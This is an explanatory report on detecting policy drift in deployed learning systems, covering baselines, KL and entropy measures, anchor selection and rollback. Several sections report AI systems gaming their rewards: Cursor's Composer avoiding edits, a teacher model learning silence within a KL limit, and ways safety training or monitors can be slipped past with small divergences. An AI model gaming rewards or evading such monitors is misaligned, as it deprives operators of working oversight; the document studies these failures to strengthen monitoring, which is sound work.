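# Monitoring policy drift in deployed learning systems and rolling back to a baseline policy

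## What is policy drift, and what is a baseline policy?

Policy drift is a change in the behaviour of a deployed learning system relative to its baseline policy, the version that its operator tested and approved. A monitoring scheme compares the deployed system with the baseline, raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount, and sets out how the operator should respond, from waiting to restoring the baseline. The methods come from reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its actions), the statistics of changing data streams, and the way software firms release new versions in stages.

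Many AI products stay the same between releases. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the definition also covers systems that do not adapt. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that most language model providers release a new model every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Tab model much more often. The model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the user reactions that train the next one. At that pace, a version examined closely last month is many versions behind the one in use.

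### Policies, and a running example

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs. For each situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that orders the stories on the MSN homepage. The situation there is a reader's location and reading history, and the actions are the articles on offer. The service picked at random 33% of the time to learn about articles it would otherwise never show, and it logged the probability of every choice. For Cursor's Tab, the situation is the state of the programmer's code, and the actions are the possible suggestions, including none at all. A chatbot also has a policy, but it has far too many possible answers to list, so a monitor has to sort them into kinds or work from samples.

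Suppose a support assistant can answer a customer, refer the customer to a human, or refuse. The operator stores a test request in which a customer asks for a refund shortly after the deadline. On that request, the baseline policy answers with probability 0.70, refers with probability 0.25 and refuses with probability 0.05. After the assistant has learned from customers' reactions for some weeks, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01.

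The assistant is invented, but Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar tech-support system that chooses a response to a query and loses reward when the customer asks for a human. Such a reward favors fewer referrals whether or not the customer's problem is solved, so a shift like the one above would not be surprising. It is less clear whether the shift is a fault. The drop in refusals from one in twenty to one in a hundred is an improvement if the old refusals were needless, but a problem if they kept the company from promising refunds it does not owe.

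### What a baseline contains

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *baseline configuration* as a documented set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, and can change only through a change-control procedure. For a learned policy, this means a frozen version, its test evidence, and its approval.

Freezing a version takes more than saving the model's weights. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a proposal for language models with external memory, lists what must be fixed to make a configuration reproducible, including the saved weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), the memory snapshot, the index from which the system retrieves documents, and the rules for scoring and ending an output. Changing the tokenizer alone can alter what a search finds. Even with all of this fixed, different hardware and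 software may not produce identical outputs, so a monitor has to tolerate some difference between the outputs of a restored version and those of the original.

The test evidence holds only for the conditions of the test. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, asks the operator to freeze a candidate before drawing its test sample, and to draw the sample from data not used to build the candidate. If someone modifies the candidate because of a test result, the new version needs a fresh sample or a method that accounts for the reuse. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a governance proposal for autonomous robots, treat the baseline as a certified region instead of a point, and include in it the range of environments tested. Anywhere inside the region, the distance from the baseline counts as zero. If the support assistant's operator had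 approved any referral probability from 0.20 to 0.30 on the refund request, the current 0.19 would lie just outside the region.

Regulators can also approve changes to a system before they are made. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a medical-device manufacturer can submit a plan with its US application that describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will validate them, and what their impact will be. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. In European law, the European Commission's *Recital 128* similarly does not count changes to a system that continues to learn as a "substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the original conformity check. A system can therefore differ from its frozen baseline and still operate within its approval.

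The baseline is also distinct from the version now in service, which engineers call the incumbent. Lonkar uses both. A candidate must improve on the incumbent in at least one declared objective, and its protected abilities must hold up against a fixed, numbered reference version.

### How behaviour changes after release

The most direct cause of policy drift is the system's own learning. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor first runs each version against tests meant to expose regressions. These tests matter because training on recent cases can erode older abilities, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

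Other systems retrain on a schedule. The recommender in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) recomputes its starting scores for new and changed items once a day and adds users' click data every hour. Retraining can also happen across model generations. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) examines training each new model on the previous model's outputs that users chose to keep or share. Users tend to share correct outputs, and planning skill rose from one generation to the next. But the users' choices then act as an implicit reward that the developer can hardly control.

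Operators also update deployed systems by hand. *DeepTravel* (2025) describes how DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, maintains its travel-planning agent. Annotators watch the live service and label its failures, engineers train an updated model, and the product team validates it before release. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medication assistant whose developers also collect ambiguous or badly handled cases from the live system. They compared a new model with the previous production model for four weeks by splitting traffic between the two.

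A policy can drift without any change to the model's weights. Lonkar points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, memory, tools and workflow, and a change to any of them can change the policy. According to *KYA* (2026), a one-line edit to a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) can do so without leaving a trace in ordinary monitoring logs. *KYA* proposes computing a digital fingerprint over 18 configuration fields, so that any edit to them shows up. A fingerprint of the operator's own settings still misses changes to the provider's model, to the behaviour of a connected tool or to the documents that the system retrieves. The policy has drifted if any of these changes, by the operator or anyone else, alters the spread of actions that the same request produces.

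### When the world changes instead

The world in which a system acts also changes, and it can be hard to distinguish this from a change in the policy using live statistics alone. Here *x* is the input and *y* is the correct output or the eventual outcome. Covariate drift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs. Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the relation between an input and its correct output or outcome. Corrupted input is a fault in the data feed that changes the recorded *x* when nothing outside has changed.

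The terminology for drift varies between papers. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely used review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, including covariate drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "virtual drift" and "data drift" as names for what this report calls covariate drift, and "real drift" as a name for concept drift in the narrow sense. The narrow sense is the useful one for choosing how to respond to drift.

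Suppose the support assistant's operator ignores the stored request and counts actions on live traffic. Last month the shares were 70% answers, 25% referrals and 5% refusals; this month they are 80%, 19% and 1%. The change sets off an alarm, but the policy may not have changed. Suppose the assistant answers 82.5% of routine questions and refers the rest, while it answers 32.5% of disputes, refers 47.5% and refuses 20%. The same policy then produces exactly last month's shares when there are three routine questions to every dispute, and exactly this month's when there are nineteen. This change in the mix of requests is covariate drift, and rolling back would achieve nothing because the old version would behave in the same way.

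*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes a real counterpart, a business that uses socio-economic data to make predictions about customers while the make-up of its customer base changes. The evidence needs attention in such a case because the tests covered a different population. Eide and Holt draw the same conclusion for robots. They call for recertification or a revised statement of where the robot may operate when the environment has drifted out of the certified range, and for restricting and retesting the robot when it has itself drifted.

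Concept drift calls for more learning. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news change the interests of many MSN readers at once, so that a reader with the same profile now clicked on something different. Restoring the previous day's policy would have brought back a front page suited to the previous day's interests. MSN instead deployed a new model every five minutes and reset the learning rate each day to keep the system sensitive to new data.

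A system should stop learning from its input data when that data is corrupted. The comment recommender checks each day's scores before using them, and if a title is missing, or more than 1% of its comments have no score, the update fails and the previous version stays in service. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) call adaptation to corrupted data an error rather than a repair. Concept drift does require retraining, but they warn that a detector that monitors only the error rate may not distinguish it from corruption.

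Composer is a case where the system itself drifted. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, and the rate of editing began to fall. Vaguer requests from users could also have caused such a fall, and in that case asking more questions would have been the right behaviour. Cursor's staff traced the fall to the reward function, which they then changed.

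A policy can therefore be far from the baseline without being faulty. Sadeghian and colleagues give the extreme case, a data stream in which the correct answers flip. A correctly retrained model then disagrees with the outdated one on nearly every input, so an operator who rolled back because of disagreement alone would discard the correct model.

Stored test requests help to separate the causes because they stay the same when customers change. Apart from sampling noise, any change in the results on these requests comes from the system. An operator also needs live data to detect changes in the world. The causes can never be separated perfectly in a system that learns from its own traffic. Agarwal and colleagues note that clicks on "clickbait" arrive quickly and can temporarily bias the system towards it, and a system that rarely tries the alternatives keeps reinforcing its own choices.

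### The monitoring loop

The schemes use different terms but follow the same loop. They compare the system with its baseline, decide whether the difference matters, respond, and return to normal service. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (2026) traces this pattern to older work on self-adaptive software, which monitors its own behaviour, compares it with objectives and starts a correction when the two diverge.

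The two versions can be compared by behaviour or by results. A behavioural comparison gives both versions the same stored situations and measures how far apart their action probabilities are, often with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It can run immediately because it doesn't need outcomes, whereas a comparison of results has to wait for them. Agarwal and colleagues use the logged probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed on the same traffic, and suggest rolling back when the current policy's performance deviates too far from the estimate for the previous best policy.

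Deciding whether a difference matters takes judgement about what the system is for. After training on users' reactions, Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted those it made 28% more often. Cursor wanted this change and had designed the reward so that making no suggestion scored better than making a poor one. Its Composer model also learned to do less, but Cursor corrected that change. A monitor that counted only how often each model acted would have flagged both changes.

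Operators can respond to drift in several ways, which they can combine. Retraining fits a new version to recent data, and waiting leaves the current version in service while people investigate. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier stored one, as operators did with chatbot updates in 2025. A lockdown freezes learning, restricts the permitted actions or stops the service until the system passes a check. During a lockdown, a fixed and usually simpler fallback policy may take control. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a scheme for robots and similar systems, the monitor often responds to mild drift by restricting an upgraded component, and stronger drift triggers a rollback.

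Before a replacement serves everyone, the operator can try it in a canary release, which gives the new version a small share of traffic, or in a shadow run, in which a version computes its outputs on live traffic without acting on them. Sadeghian and colleagues use both. Their new model first receives 20% of the traffic. If it performs well enough, it receives all of it, while the old model keeps making predictions in a shadow run for comparison.

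A system also needs a rule for returning to normal service. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, Sadeghian and colleagues forbid retraining until 200 consecutive inputs are clean or a time limit expires. Eide and Holt show that without such a rule, if a robot's permissions depend on the worst score it has ever recorded, they can only shrink, and repeated faulty sensor readings eventually remove them all.

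Restoring an earlier version brings back little more than the old configuration. If the support assistant has promised refunds that the company does not owe, those promises still stand after the rollback, and the operator has to deal with them separately.

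## How is the distance between a policy and its baseline measured?

To compare a policy with its baseline on a stored situation, a monitor usually computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between their action probabilities. Let *b*(*a*) be the probability that the baseline gives to action *a*, and *n*(*a*) the probability that the new policy gives it. The divergence from the baseline to the new policy is

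KL(*b* ‖ *n*) = Σ *b*(*a*) ln [*b*(*a*) / *n*(*a*)],

with the sum running over all possible actions. It is zero when the policies agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

On the support assistant's refund request, the probabilities of answering, referring and refusing went from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The three terms of KL(*b* ‖ *n*) are −0.093, 0.069 and 0.080, which add up to 0.056 nats. Refusals fell by fewer percentage points than referrals but contribute more to the total, because their probability fell to a fifth of its earlier value. Exchanging the two policies gives KL(*n* ‖ *b*), which weights the log ratios by the new probabilities and equals 0.039 nats.

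Two other common measures give the same value whichever policy comes first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.10, which is the most probability that any action or group of actions has gained or lost. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two policies' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is 0.011 nats here and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

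The measures respond to different kinds of change. The table adds two more invented changes to the same baseline. In one, the assistant stops refusing and refers those cases to a human. In the other, it issues a refund itself 1% of the time, which the baseline never did, and answers less often by the same amount.

| Measure | Shift in the running example | Refusals stop | Assistant starts issuing refunds |
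|---|---|---|---|
| KL(*b* ‖ *n*) | 0.056 | infinite | 0.010 |
| KL(*n* ‖ *b*) | 0.039 | 0.055 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

KL(*b* ‖ *n*) is most sensitive to behaviour that the new policy has lost. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) uses this direction for a test that a changed model must pass before deployment. KL(*n* ‖ *b*) is most sensitive to behaviour that the baseline rarely or never showed, and chatbot developers usually limit this direction during training. A monitor that computed just KL(*b* ‖ *n*) would record only 0.010 nats for an assistant that had begun to pay out money, so an operator who worries about both lost and new behaviour needs both directions.

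Total variation is the same whether probability shifts to a new action or to an old one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a policy trained for reward under a total variation limit raises the probability only of the highest-scoring actions, even when the baseline is fully trustworthy. A finite KL(*n* ‖ *b*) guarantees that any action with zero probability under the baseline keeps zero probability. This guarantee is weak in practice because neural networks rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero. If the baseline had issued refunds one time in a million, the infinite entry in the table would fall to 0.08 nats.

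### Computing the figure

When a policy has a short list of actions, the monitor computes the distance exactly by querying both the policy and its baseline on the stored request and adding up the terms.

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and there is no limit to the number of possible responses. Practitioners can't sum over all of them, so they estimate the divergence from samples, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) explain in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The simplest method generates responses with one model and averages the log ratio of each response's probability under the two models. The estimate is right on average but noisy. For the support assistant, with samples from the new policy, each answer contributes 0.13, each referral −0.27 and each refusal −1.61. Ten samples with nine answers and one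 refusal would give −0.04, although the true value is 0.039 and KL can never be negative.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by calculating the exact KL divergence at each position in a sampled answer, using the probabilities both models give to every possible next token. Adding these figures along the answer gives an estimate that cannot be negative. They tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, which they had fine-tuned to write favourable film reviews. The old and new methods both put the tuned model's divergence from the original at 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the new method lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. Another estimator, which many training libraries use because it is never negative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It became unstable on the rare unfavourable reviews, which the original model was far more likely to write than the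 tuned one.

Divergence adds up over the length of an answer, so a figure means little without its unit of length. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens. For comparison, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy of its test text, the unpredictability that remains even for a good model, at about 0.71 bits per byte. A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about a seventh of that, but it adds up to 100 bits, or 69 nats, over a 1,000-byte answer.

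Sometimes the operator sees only outputs, such as when another company runs the model. The monitor then has to sort the outputs into kinds and compare the counts, which hides any change within a kind. For example, two replies may both count as answers even though only one promises a refund. Rare kinds can also make the estimated KL divergence infinite. If the new assistant refuses 1% of the time, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no refusals, and the raw counts then give an infinite KL(*b* ‖ *n*). Analysts can avoid this by adding a small amount to every count, or by using total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stay finite. The alarm threshold still has to allow for sampling error.

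### Which situations to compare

The measured distance between two models depends on the prompts used to compare them. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, measures the KL divergence between the trained model and its base at each token position. The divergence is high throughout the answers to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. A monitor that took its anchors (the stored situations on which it compares policies) only from general prompts would have measured little change, even though the model's handling of dangerous requests had changed a great deal.

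A random sample of live traffic is a natural anchor set, but it contains mostly common requests. If one in 10,000 requests is of a certain hazardous kind, a random set of 1,000 anchors has a 90% chance of containing none. Ariq and Shahid recommend adding known safety-critical cases, cases at the boundaries between tasks, cases chosen to cover the range of inputs, and cases where old and new behaviour conflict. They keep the anchors out of training, because good performance on examples the model trained on is weaker evidence. For a chatbot or an agent, an anchor should include the whole history up to the decision, since two versions can give the same first reply and differ later.

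The operator also has to choose how to combine the divergences from different anchors. Suppose that 999 anchors are unchanged and one has a divergence of 5 nats. The mean is 0.005, well within a budget of 0.05, but the maximum is 100 times the budget. Five nats is a drastic change. If the baseline always refused the request on that anchor, the new policy refuses it less than 1% of the time.

Ariq and Shahid therefore use the maximum, which also identifies the anchor that needs inspection. However, a single corrupted or outdated anchor can then block a useful update. An operator could instead allow a fixed number of anchors to exceed the budget, such as ten out of 1,000, but there would be no limit on how far those ten could move. The maximum seems better for safety-critical anchors, with a person reviewing any that look out of date. The mean is still useful for describing how much ordinary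 behaviour has changed.

### From divergence to performance

A divergence budget is easier to interpret if it limits how much performance can change. Ariq and Shahid use standard results to derive such a limit for a task of *H* steps in which each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, assuming that KL(*b* ‖ *n*) is at most *k* in every situation the baseline can reach.

1. The probability of a complete run is the product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment responds to both policies in the same way, so its factors cancel when one divides one probability by the other. The divergence between complete runs is then the expected sum of the divergences at each step, which is at most *Hk*.
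2. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. The total variation between complete runs is therefore at most √(*Hk*/2).
3. The average reward per step in a run also lies between 0 and 1. The expected value of such a quantity cannot differ between two distributions by more than their total variation.

The average reward per step can therefore change by at most √(*Hk*/2). With *k* = 0.05, the limit is 0.16 for a single step and 0.5 for ten steps. At forty steps it reaches 1 and is no longer useful, since an average between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. To guarantee a change of no more than 0.1 over forty steps, the operator would need to lower *k* to 0.0005 nats per step, a hundredth of its original value.

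This is a worst case, and the actual change may be much smaller. The limit holds for any reward in the stated range, including the one the operator cares about but has not been able to write down, but it depends on several assumptions.

The budget must hold in every situation the baseline can reach, but a monitor checks only the anchors. To bound the divergence elsewhere, Ariq and Shahid assume that every protected situation lies within a distance *ρ* of some anchor, and that the divergence changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. If the largest divergence on the anchors is *ε*, then *k* is at most *ε* + *Lρ*. They did not estimate *L* or *ρ* in their experiment, and both would be hard to establish for a large language model.

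The environment must also stay the same, so the limit does not cover a change in customers or tools. Rewards must be bounded, so a rare disaster cannot count for more than any other complete failure. The deployed system must also sample actions from the probabilities that the monitor compared. A system that always takes the most probable action can reverse its behaviour when two probabilities move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, a divergence of only 0.0008 nats.

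### Why equal divergences can differ in harm

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of actions, not on their consequences. Suppose the baseline refers a disputed refund to a human with probability 0.90, answers with probability 0.05 and refuses with probability 0.05. One update moves four percentage points from referrals to answers, and another moves them from referrals to refusals. Both have a KL(*b* ‖ *n*) of 0.012 nats, and any other divergence measure that ignores what the actions mean would also score them equally. But the first update may commit the company to refunds it does not owe, while the second turns away customers who should have reached a person.

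When a policy generates text, much of its divergence from the baseline may have no practical importance. *EOPSA* (2026), a safety training method in which a student model learns from a version of itself acting as teacher, sorts the tokens on which the two diverge. Tokens that matter for safety were 29.0% of those examined and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. The other 51.7% came from function words and other tokens that the paper classes as stylistic noise. A rephrased greeting can raise the measured divergence more than a missing "not", so someone has to read or test the outputs before deciding whether a large divergence is a fault.

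### Reward hacking within a KL limit

Developers also limit KL during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to maximise a reward learned from people's ratings, minus a penalty that grows with KL(*n* ‖ *b*). The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward but does badly at what its designers wanted. A policy that hacks its reward within a KL limit would also stay below a monitoring alarm set at that limit.

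Cohen and colleagues had a language model play a teacher in conversation with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the total KL from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, so silence on both sides reliably produced reward. Switching to silence used much of the 20 nats in the first few replies. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat policy in 84.7%.

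A policy can change a lot within 10 nats because making an event certain requires a KL(*n* ‖ *b*) of only −ln *p*, where *p* is the event's probability under the baseline. Ten nats are enough for a policy to always do something that the baseline does once in 22,000 conversations. An operator who had tested the baseline on a few thousand conversations would probably never have seen it. The experiment also shows that KL per token can be misleading. In longer conversations with the same limit on total KL, the average per token fell, but silence became no rarer, and with a limit of 20 nats it became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total.

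They trace the problem to baselines that imitate people. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, and training for reward can make these actions more likely. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, while the policy is infinitely far from the people. They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator would give it, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this for a large model. The theory also concerns an idealised learner, and the experiment supports only parts of it.

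Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a policy can exploit errors in its reward function even when its KL divergence from the baseline is close to zero. Suppose a faulty reward function gives a score of 1,000,000 to one of the baseline's answers in ten million. Raising the frequency of that answer to one in 100,000 adds about 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of less than 0.00004 nats, but users gain nothing. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases, there is always a larger one to exploit, so the average reward can grow without limit as the divergence shrinks towards zero.

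The same paper gives reasons to think this is uncommon at present. In the model it analyses, loosening the KL penalty improves outcomes when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, a policy that produced the highest-scoring text they could find 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the baseline, but its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they expect that future reward functions may have heavier tails. A ceiling on the reward removes the problem, which is consistent with the square-root limit above, where rewards cannot exceed 1.

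A policy also affects which situations it encounters, and comparing actions alone can miss this. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. They show a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the baseline and stayed close to it in action probabilities, while the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range because the effects of small differences at each step accumulated.

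Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action. They also prefer chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so rises much faster when a policy does something the baseline rarely did. In the insulin task, the baseline's true reward was −72.6 thousand, and training with no penalty gave −599.0 thousand. The best penalty on action KL prevented that collapse but did not improve on the baseline, giving −73.4 thousand. Chi-squared divergence over states and actions gave −47.6 thousand.

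For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of comparison are the same, and the ordinary penalty did help. The chatbot scored 16.81 with the penalty and 9.16 without it, while the baseline scored 16.37. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ as developers train agents on long conversations and tool use. An operator of such an agent cannot rely on anchors collected from the old version's traffic, because they may not include the states the new version reaches. A shadow run has the same weakness, because the new version's actions never take effect. The operator needs a simulator or a small live release to see which states the new policy reaches.

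### Losing safety training within a KL limit

Safety training can be easy to undo because it may change only a small part of each answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) drew attention to this weakness, and *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) summarises the finding that most of the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its original often lies in the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because a language model tends to continue consistently once an answer begins with the words of a refusal, so the later tokens need little change during training.

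A later update could therefore remove refusals by changing only how answers begin. If five opening tokens each diverge by 1 nat and the other 495 do not change, the average is 0.01 nats per token, which is easy to dismiss. Recording KL by position, as *SAVeR²* does, would reveal the change. The operator can also test refusals directly by giving the model harmful instructions and counting the harmful answers. The 2024 paper on shallow alignment uses 330 such instructions.

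There is good evidence that a KL penalty can protect safety training, though it has drawbacks. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied models that learn from narrow harmful data, such as bad legal advice, and then misbehave on unrelated questions. After training on the legal data, a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 25.29% of general questions. With a penalty on KL from the original model, the share was 2.21%, still above the original model's 0.08%. The penalty produced similar relative reductions on medical, security and programming data. Each figure comes from a single run.

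The penalty restricts useful change as well as harmful change. On an invented form of algebra in which the operators swap meanings, ordinary training brought accuracy to between 30% and 38%, while the model trained with the penalty scored 1% or less. This drawback may be smaller on realistic tasks, since on questions in Faroese, a language the model initially handled poorly, the penalised model scored 44.55% against 41.60% for ordinary training. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misbehaviour back. An operator who relied on the penalty would have to keep it in place, or repeat the safety tests, at every later update.

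*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a narrower limit, which keeps the KL divergence from the original model low on a separate set of safety examples, whereas Kaczér and colleagues compute their penalty on the new training data. This leaves the model freer to change on the task it has to learn, while limiting change on requests where the operator wants to preserve the old behaviour.

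## What do entropy and volatility measures show?

Policy entropy measures how evenly the system spreads its probability over actions, and volatility measures how much a monitored figure moves from one period to the next. Both are easier to compute than a KL divergence, which requires running the baseline alongside the new policy. They need only the deployed system and a record of its earlier figures. Either can alert an operator to a change, but the operator still has to find out what the system now does differently.

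### Policy entropy

The entropy of a policy *n* in a given situation is

H(*n*) = −Σ *n*(*a*) ln *n*(*a*),

in nats, with the sum running over all actions. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action, and highest when all actions are equally likely. With three actions the maximum is ln 3, about 1.10. On the refund request, the support assistant's baseline probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 contribute 0.250, 0.347 and 0.150, for an entropy of 0.746. The later probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 give 0.540, so the assistant has become more predictable.

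If an update swaps the baseline's first and last probabilities, the assistant answers 5% of the time and refuses 70% of the time. The entropy is still 0.746, because the formula adds the same three terms in a different order. An entropy monitor would therefore record no change, even though customers would notice at once. The KL divergence from the baseline is 1.72 nats, about thirty times that of the earlier shift.

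*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's policy entropy as the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over all positions in the model's answers. The model already computes these probabilities, so the measure takes almost no extra computation. But it includes uncertainty about wording, so a model that always states the same fact but phrases it in many ways has high entropy.

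Entropy computed from counts of live actions also depends on the mix of requests. In the earlier example, a change in that mix lowers the entropy from 0.746 to 0.540, exactly as if the policy had changed. Live counts can also make a deterministic policy look random. An assistant that always answers routine questions and always refers disputes has zero entropy on every request, but its live actions have an entropy of 0.56 when there are three routine questions to every dispute. To avoid both errors, the monitor should compute the policy's entropy on each stored request and then average the results.

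Deliberate exploration also raises entropy. With ten articles on offer, the third of choices that Microsoft's Decision Service makes at random would keep its entropy at 1.26 nats or more, even if the learned part of the policy always preferred the same article. The operator of such a system should measure the learned part's entropy separately.

### Entropy collapse and explosion

Reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy. Training raises the probability of actions that earned a reward, so the policy tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer new ways to earn reward, and concentrates further on what it already does. If entropy collapses, the policy almost stops exploring and no longer improves.

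In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports an entropy collapse in a search agent, a language model that looks up documents to answer questions. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The agent attempts each question several times during training, and the trainer reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. As entropy fell, the attempts became alike and earned similar rewards, which left little to reinforce. The training run did not crash, and Verma notes that the reward can look acceptable during such a collapse.

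Verma then added an entropy bonus to the reward. A small bonus did not stop the collapse, and a large one caused an entropy explosion, in which the agent spread its probability so widely that its output became incoherent. No fixed bonus worked for long, because the pressure towards collapse changed during training. Loosening the limit on how fast unlikely tokens could gain probability only delayed the collapse. For the fifth version of the agent, Verma restricted the update on the few tokens that were concentrating the policy most. Entropy levelled off near 0.73, then declined slowly to about 0.64 by step 750.

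These figures suggest that no single level of entropy is healthy for every system. The first version started at less than a third of the level the fifth version held, so an operator should compare a system's entropy with its own earlier values. The figures come from one practitioner's runs. The published curves interpolate between logged points, so their start and end values are more reliable than the shape between them.

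In other runs, Verma found an early sign of trouble in the number of search steps per question, which rose sharply about 15 training steps before reward fell. An operator can log this count with little overhead, and it is easier to interpret than entropy because it describes something the agent does.

A training setting that seems unrelated to entropy can also change it. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. About 30% of the answers hit the length limit. Entropy fell when the trainer left these answers out of the update and rose when it counted them as failures.

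The cause was a mismatch between sampling and learning. Many training systems sample only from the most probable tokens, while the learning step treats the samples as if they came from the full policy. Suppose the support assistant's policy gives its three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but the trainer never samples refusals, the least likely action. The trainer then samples the actions with probabilities of 0.74, 0.26 and 0. If every sampled action receives the same small positive credit, the average update moves the policy towards those sampling probabilities, so refusals become even rarer and entropy falls. The same amount of negative credit moves the policy the other way, and entropy rises. If the trainer sampled from the full policy, the updates would cancel out on average.

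Long answers fail more often and contain more tokens, so counting them as failures makes the average credit per token negative. In Wang and colleagues' runs, leaving them out made it positive. When they sampled from the full policy, the two rules produced no distinguishable difference in entropy. On a 9-billion-parameter model, two ways of correcting the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the full policy also raised accuracy on unseen problems, by 8.2 and 8.8 points after ten steps. An operator who sees entropy move after an update should therefore check the sampling settings before attributing the change to the reward.

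### When falling entropy is successful learning

A model that has learned to solve an arithmetic problem should give the right answer nearly every time, so its entropy on that problem should fall. Zhang and colleagues cite a formula that Cui and colleagues found empirically for training with checkable rewards:

*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*,

where *R* is performance, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, and reaches its ceiling of *b* − *a* when entropy is zero. If the formula held for Verma's first run, the fall from 0.188 to 0.070 would have used up about 65% of the improvement still available. By this account, a fall in entropy is the price of better performance, and a policy with very little entropy left has little room to improve through more of the same training.

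The relation depends on a reward that tracks correctness. Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded models for confidence, which pushes entropy down, without checking their answers. For most of the models that had not yet had instruction training, accuracy on mathematics tests rose for about the first 20 steps, then fell, eventually below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving answers in the requested format. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became rarer. One model already specialised in mathematics kept improving throughout.

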